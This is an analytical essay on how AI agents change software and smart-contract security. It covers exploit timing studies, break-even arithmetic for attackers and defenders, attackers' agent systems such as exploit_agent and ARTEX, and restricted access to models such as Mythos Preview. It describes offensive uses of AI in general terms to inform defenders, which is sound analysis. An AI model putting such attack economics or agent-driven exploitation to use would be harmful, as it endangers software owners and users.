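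Finding flaws before attackers do matters a great deal for smart contracts. Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, built an agent that writes exploits and tests them on forked chains, and tried it on 36 past thefts. For 19 of these, they also worked out when the flaw first became exploitable, and in 83% of those cases the theft came more than an hour later. They write that half the flaws lasted longer than 24 days, but this is probably a slip for 24 hours. Their table of delays implies that a search starting one day after the flaw appeared would have been too late in half the cases, and one starting a week after in about 61%. (In their abstract, a week's delay cuts the chance of success from 86–89% to 6–21%, but this overstates the effect, because only the second range counts the runs in which the agent failed to write an exploit.) A search before deployment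 can't be too late. The thefts date from 2021 to 2025, mostly before thieves had capable agents, so the time available is probably shorter now.

Attackers have advantages too. An attacker needs only one dangerous flaw, so a developer has to find them all. If a program has 10 dangerous flaws and a search has an independent 90% chance of finding each, the search finds all of them only 35% of the time (0.9^10). An attacker can also skip well-tested programs and look for a neglected one, or keep a copy of the code and search it when a better model comes out. In Dedaub's tests, agents improved enough in four months to find more than a quarter of the bugs that earlier agents had missed.

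Building the exploit is also becoming less of an obstacle. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that this was one of Anthropic's main reasons for restricting Mythos Preview. They were most worried that the model could turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and combine those into a complete one. Repair may not be keeping up. In CyberChainBench, by Huang and colleagues, the best agent scored 43.7% for exploiting contracts and 23.4% for repairing them, but the two tasks are scored differently, so the gap is only suggestive.

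According to daily.dev's summary of the April post by Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic expects that AI may favour attackers during the transition but will help defenders more in the long term. The website mythos.one reports that Anthropic compares this to fuzzers, which eventually benefited defenders more than attackers. Google's *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* (deSouza, 2026) similarly forecasts that developers will eventually build these abilities into their work and code will be harder to exploit than ever, but only after "a critical window of risk". Both parts of this forecast suit a company that sells defensive tools, so neither should be taken on trust.

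Testing with AI agents before release is partly comparable to fuzzing. A project that fuzzes its code continuously leaves few flaws for an outsider to find with the same fuzzer. But a new model can find flaws that the last one missed, so a developer who has finished searching with one model has to search again with the next.

### When does a search pay?

A thief who searches contracts in bulk gains, on average,

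pv – c

per contract, where p is the share of contracts the thief successfully exploits, v is the average takings from each of those, and c is the cost of searching one contract. In the 2025 experiment by Xiao and colleagues, the agents exploited 2 of 2,849 contracts for an average of $1,847, and each search cost $1.22:

2/2,849 × $1,847 – $1.22 = $1.30 – $1.22, or about 8 cents.

The thief's profit over all 2,849 contracts comes to $218. If the agents had missed the more valuable flaw, the thief would have lost nearly $2,300. Two successes are too few to estimate p, the chance of success per contract, precisely. It could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 12,000 to 1 in 400. The thief would lose $1.06 per contract at the low end of that range and gain $3.46 at the high end.

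The result is just as sensitive to the other quantities:

| Change to the 2025 search | Share exploited (p) | Cost per search (c) | Gain per contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 in 2,849 | $1.22 | $0.08 |
| Two thirds less computation | 2 in 2,849 | $0.41 | $0.89 |
| Costlier model, same flaws found | 2 in 2,849 | $2.39 | –$1.09 |
| Costlier model, twice as many found | 4 in 2,849 | $2.39 | $0.20 |
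| Stolen computation | 2 in 2,849 | $0 | $1.30 |

The second row uses the fall that Xiao and colleagues measured between Claude models released within six months of each other. They measured it only on successful exploits, but most of the money goes on searches that find nothing. The $2.39 is what Huang and colleagues paid per contract with GPT-5.5, a newer model, when the agent already knew the kind of flaw and its location, so a blind search could cost more. A better model makes theft more profitable only if it finds enough extra flaws to cover its price. However, Xiao and colleagues consider their own $1.22 a rough upper bound, since thieves could use patterns in the bytecode to skip contracts that are unlikely to be exploitable.

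The last row is realistic for some criminals. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes attackers who broke into companies' cloud accounts and used up their AI allowances, sometimes running up more than $100,000 in a day. At $1.22 each, $100,000 would pay for about 82,000 searches, enough to cover all 73,542 standard tokens launched on BNB Chain in the six months that Xiao and colleagues studied. Nobody has reported that these attackers searched contracts, but an attacker who pays nothing for computation would profit from even a very rare flaw.

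The formula also leaves out competition. Only one person can take the money, and in the 2025 experiment somebody else reached both flaws soon after the agents did. As searches get cheaper, more thieves will look at each contract and each will earn less, but the owner will still lose the money no matter who takes it.

Gervais and Zhou study a race of this kind, in which an attacker and a defender both scan each new contract with the same tool for $3 and have an equal chance of finding a flaw first. If 1 contract in 1,000 has a flaw worth V, the attacker gains on average

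0.001 × V/2 – $3,

which is positive when V exceeds $6,000. Their defender is an outsider who earns a bug bounty of 10% of V, and so breaks even only at $60,000. Winnings also pay for further searches. A $100,000 theft would fund about 33,000 more scans and the matching $10,000 bounty only 3,300, so attackers could search more and more of the market while bounty hunters fell behind.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that one side always finds the flaw. Gervais and Zhou's best model wrote a working exploit in only 54.2% of its runs. If both sides fail independently at that rate, each wins about 40% of the races, and the thresholds rise to about $7,600 and $76,000. They also leave out the cost of having people check the reports.

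The tenfold gap comes entirely from the bounty. An owner stands to lose all of V, and an owner who searches before deployment isn't racing attackers. With the same $3 scan and the same share of flawed contracts, the owner breaks even when V is $3,000, or about $5,500 at the measured success rate, both below the attacker's threshold. The model is therefore a good argument against relying on bounty hunters, but it gives owners little reason to skip testing their own contracts.

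A real audit costs the owner much more than $3. If s is the chance that the search prevents a theft, L the amount the theft would cost and C the full price of the search, including the time spent reading reports, the owner gains

sL – C.

The elaborate pipeline in Dedaub's tests cost $756 for 10,000 lines. If a developer also spends $1,000 worth of time on the reports, the total is $1,756. For a contract that will hold $100,000, the search pays if it has more than a 1.8% chance of preventing a total loss, which is probably true of a complicated, unaudited contract. For a token with $2,000 in it, the chance would have to be 88%, so only a cheap search makes sense.

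### What can an attacker find after the owner has searched?

An attacker who uses the same system as the owner may have little left to find. Repeated runs of Xue and colleagues' contract auditor found few flaws that the first run had missed. This also meant that the team could not improve its results much by repeating the search.

An attacker is more dangerous when using a different model from the defender's. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the best model missed 58 flaws in ordinary software, and the other seven together found 35 (60%) of them. Each agent was told which change to examine, so an attacker searching a whole program would probably do worse. Still, a team that searches with only one company's model can miss flaws that an attacker could find with another's.

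If a program had only a limited number of findable flaws, repeated searches would eventually leave attackers with none to find. Separate people keep finding the same flaws, which suggests that the number might be limited. OpenSSH (2026), the project behind a widely used program for logging in to remote servers, has seen "a number of cases" in which an AI tool identified a security bug and a different researcher later found it independently. Its developers infer that adversaries who don't report bugs can probably find them too, so since August they have released fixes more often instead of saving them for the next planned version. Duplicate reports to bounty schemes, and the three teams that found PHP's flaw within three weeks, also suggest that findable flaws might be limited.

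This is good evidence that a discovered flaw won't stay secret for long, and therefore that repairing it deprives attackers of something they could have used. It is weak evidence about how many flaws are left. Suppose two teams each find 20 flaws in a program and 4 of them are the same. If every flaw were equally easy to find, the program would have about

20 × 20 / 4 = 100

flaws. But the same result could come from a program with 4 obvious flaws, which both teams find, and 2,000 obscure ones, of which each team finds a different 16. Researchers who use the same models with similar prompts will also look in the same places, which produces more duplicates without any fewer flaws. OpenSSH gives no count of the cases it has seen, so even the simple estimate isn't possible there.

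Well-tested projects provide more direct evidence. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl in May, but curl's next release fixed 18, and in September Anthropic's scanner found a serious one. AI Central (2026) reports that in June an agent from the start-up depthfirst found 21 previously unknown flaws in FFmpeg's 1.5 million lines of code, some dating from 2003, for about $1,000. Two months earlier, Anthropic had published the results of its own FFmpeg search, which had cost about ten times as much. The 21 flaws cost under $50 each to find, so FFmpeg's flaws did not seem to be getting scarce, although that figure covers only the computation and AI Central doesn't say how severe the flaws were.

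These cases show that one search, even with a very good model, doesn't find every flaw in a large program. They can't show that finding every flaw is impossible, because both searches were finite and used different methods. They are also little evidence of whether the serious flaws are running out, which matters more to users than the total. Even before agents arrived, the curl project rarely rated a flaw as highly as September's, so a few months without another wouldn't mean much.

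Programs that keep changing, as curl does every day, gain new flaws. A smart contract that can't change has a fixed set of flaws, but its owner can remove them only before deployment.

### What have attackers done so far?

Google's threat-intelligence group keeps one of the most useful records of flaws that attackers have used. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, counted 100 zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. The pace rose in 2026, but attacks on known flaws rose faster. The monthly averages below come from Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026), and the middle row is the difference between the other two:

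| Flaws used by attackers, per month | 2025 | January–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| Flaws already public | about 2.5 | about 7 |
| Total | 10.5 | 18 |

August had 22 zero-days. Without it, the monthly average for 2026 would be a little over 9, close to the 2025 figure, so another month like August would change that comparison considerably. TechRadar's *It is possible that threat actors are finding it more accessible* (2026) quotes Google as saying that attackers may find it easier to have AI analyse patches and public announcements than to search for new flaws.

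In ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026), Steve Povolny of the security firm Exabeam offers two explanations for the small rise in zero-days. Either the models aren't yet good enough to find important zero-days in large numbers, or spies and brokers are finding them and keeping quiet. Povolny thinks the second is less likely because so many researchers are looking. The first is hard to maintain after the discoveries in PHP and Firefox and the thousands of flaws that Anthropic has reported. A third explanation fits better, which is that attackers have little need for new flaws while so many systems lack fixes for old ones. Google's counts can't test any of these explanations well because they include only the attacks that somebody noticed.

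Attacks have not risen in step with the number of newly published flaws. According to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), attackers used about 1 in 431 of the flaws published in the first eight months of 2026, or 0.23%. VulnCheck found that in the first half of the year, flaws discovered by AI were no more or less likely than others to be exploited, according to CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs*. VulnCheck has since identified two exploited flaws among the 442 CVEs it credits to Anthropic, or 0.45%. That is about twice the general rate, but with only two cases the true share could be from about 0.05% to 1.6%. This is too little evidence to support the claim that agents find exactly what attackers want, or the claim that their findings are harmless.

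A flaw found by AI can attract attackers once it is public. An agent from the company Hacktron found one in BeyondTrust's remote-support software, and Google saw one group exploit it within four days of publication and five more within a week. Google calls such cases an early indicator, not an established trend.

### Attacks built with agents

In May Google reported the first zero-day exploit it believed an attacker had developed with AI. AI Central says the exploit bypasses a second login check and that its code contained an invented severity score and textbook-style explanations, both typical of a language model. AI Central also says the exploit was "used in the wild", but Google says only that a criminal planned a large attack, which Google's discovery may have prevented. The signs in the code suggest that AI wrote the exploit, but a person may still have found the flaw.

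In November Google described exploit_agent, a system it had found on an exposed server that also held data stolen from victims. When a developer publishes a fix for a popular web application, the system compares the code before and after, works out what the fix was for, then drafts an exploit and runs it, all without human involvement. Google said this was the first time it had seen attackers automate the whole process. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes, however, that the system attacks n-days, which are flaws developers have already fixed, and that Google didn't establish that the system's exploits were responsible for the stolen data. A comment in one of the system's files called it a pilot.

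A system like this can't use a flaw that the developers repaired before release, because no user ever ran the faulty version. Testing before release therefore protects best against the kind of attack that has grown most. But when teams search old code, each fix they publish gives attackers a clue, and users stay exposed until they install it. Hackaday describes a recent OpenSSH flaw that let strangers log in to certain accounts on some Linux systems. Attackers were using it within days, and one group installed a backdoor that seemed to have been written with AI.

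Attackers also use agents for other stages of a break-in. Help Net Security reports that they have adopted several open-source agent systems designed for legitimate security testing. One of them, ARTEX, prompted an FBI alert in November, after attackers had used it since at least August against banks, hospitals, government bodies and others. These tools find simple flaws and change tactics when something fails, but they are easy to detect. Google says they "trade stealth for velocity". Agents also produce many exploits that don't work. After the PHP fixes came out, hundreds of these appeared online, and defenders had to check each one.

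Finding a flaw also takes less skill than it did. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026), a CyberScoop reporter with no coding experience, describes finding one in six hours with two free AI models. One model advised Otto to look at add-ons for WordPress, a system for building websites, especially those that manage files. Otto chose WPIDE, which more than 40,000 sites use. The flaw let a malicious page trick a logged-in administrator's browser into making changes to the site. A security firm confirmed it within 24 hours, and it now has a CVE number.

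We can't tell from one success how often beginners succeed, and Otto knew the security industry well. Otto also chose an easy kind of flaw, which requires an administrator to visit the wrong page, and didn't have to attack anybody. The result is still bad news for developers who rely on attackers lacking skill or patience. But the plugin's developers could have run the same free models before releasing it, and a few hours' work might have been enough to find the flaw.

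### Who gets the strongest models?

AI companies have tried to give defenders a head start by restricting access to their most capable models, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. OpenAI planned to release a similar model through Trusted Access for Cyber, its existing programme for approved users, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Anthropic's *Defend at the pace threats now demand* describes the company's chosen partners as organisations that maintain critical infrastructure or software "the world depends on", and says Anthropic is developing safeguards so that it can eventually offer these abilities more widely.

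A head start helps defenders only if they fix flaws before it ends. The team in the earlier example, which began with 300 flaws and reduced its backlog by 15 a week, would still have 105 after a 13-week head start. In April, more than 99% of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched, according to daily.dev. In early November, Anthropic's dashboard showed patches for only 629 of the 5,087 flaws the company had reported to open-source projects. For many projects, more time with a stronger model would just have added to the list of flaws to fix.

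The head start will not last either. Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand* predicts that these abilities will be widely available within months. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are some months behind the best restricted ones, and no company can withdraw them or monitor their use. The exploit_agent system used several leading commercial models as well as open-weight models running on local machines. Criminals also resell stolen access to commercial models. Approval programmes can keep attackers away from the newest model for a while, but they don't prevent attacks with slightly older ones.

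Those older models are already useful for finding flaws. Calif used only generally available models on PHP, and the models Otto used were free. This weakens the argument that restricting access to models protects the public, but also means that a team without special access can do a useful search before release. Such a team probably can't find the hardest flaws before attackers get a model comparable to the restricted ones.

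Large companies and well-known open-source projects are the most likely to receive early access. The developers of a plugin with 40,000 users, a hospital's in-house software or a newly launched token would rarely qualify, so they get a stronger model only when it is released to everyone, including attackers. Free scanning services help some open-source projects, but not private ones. Approving more people for early access would help, but checking them is difficult, especially in crypto, where honest developers are often anonymous and the company granting access would struggle to tell them from thieves.
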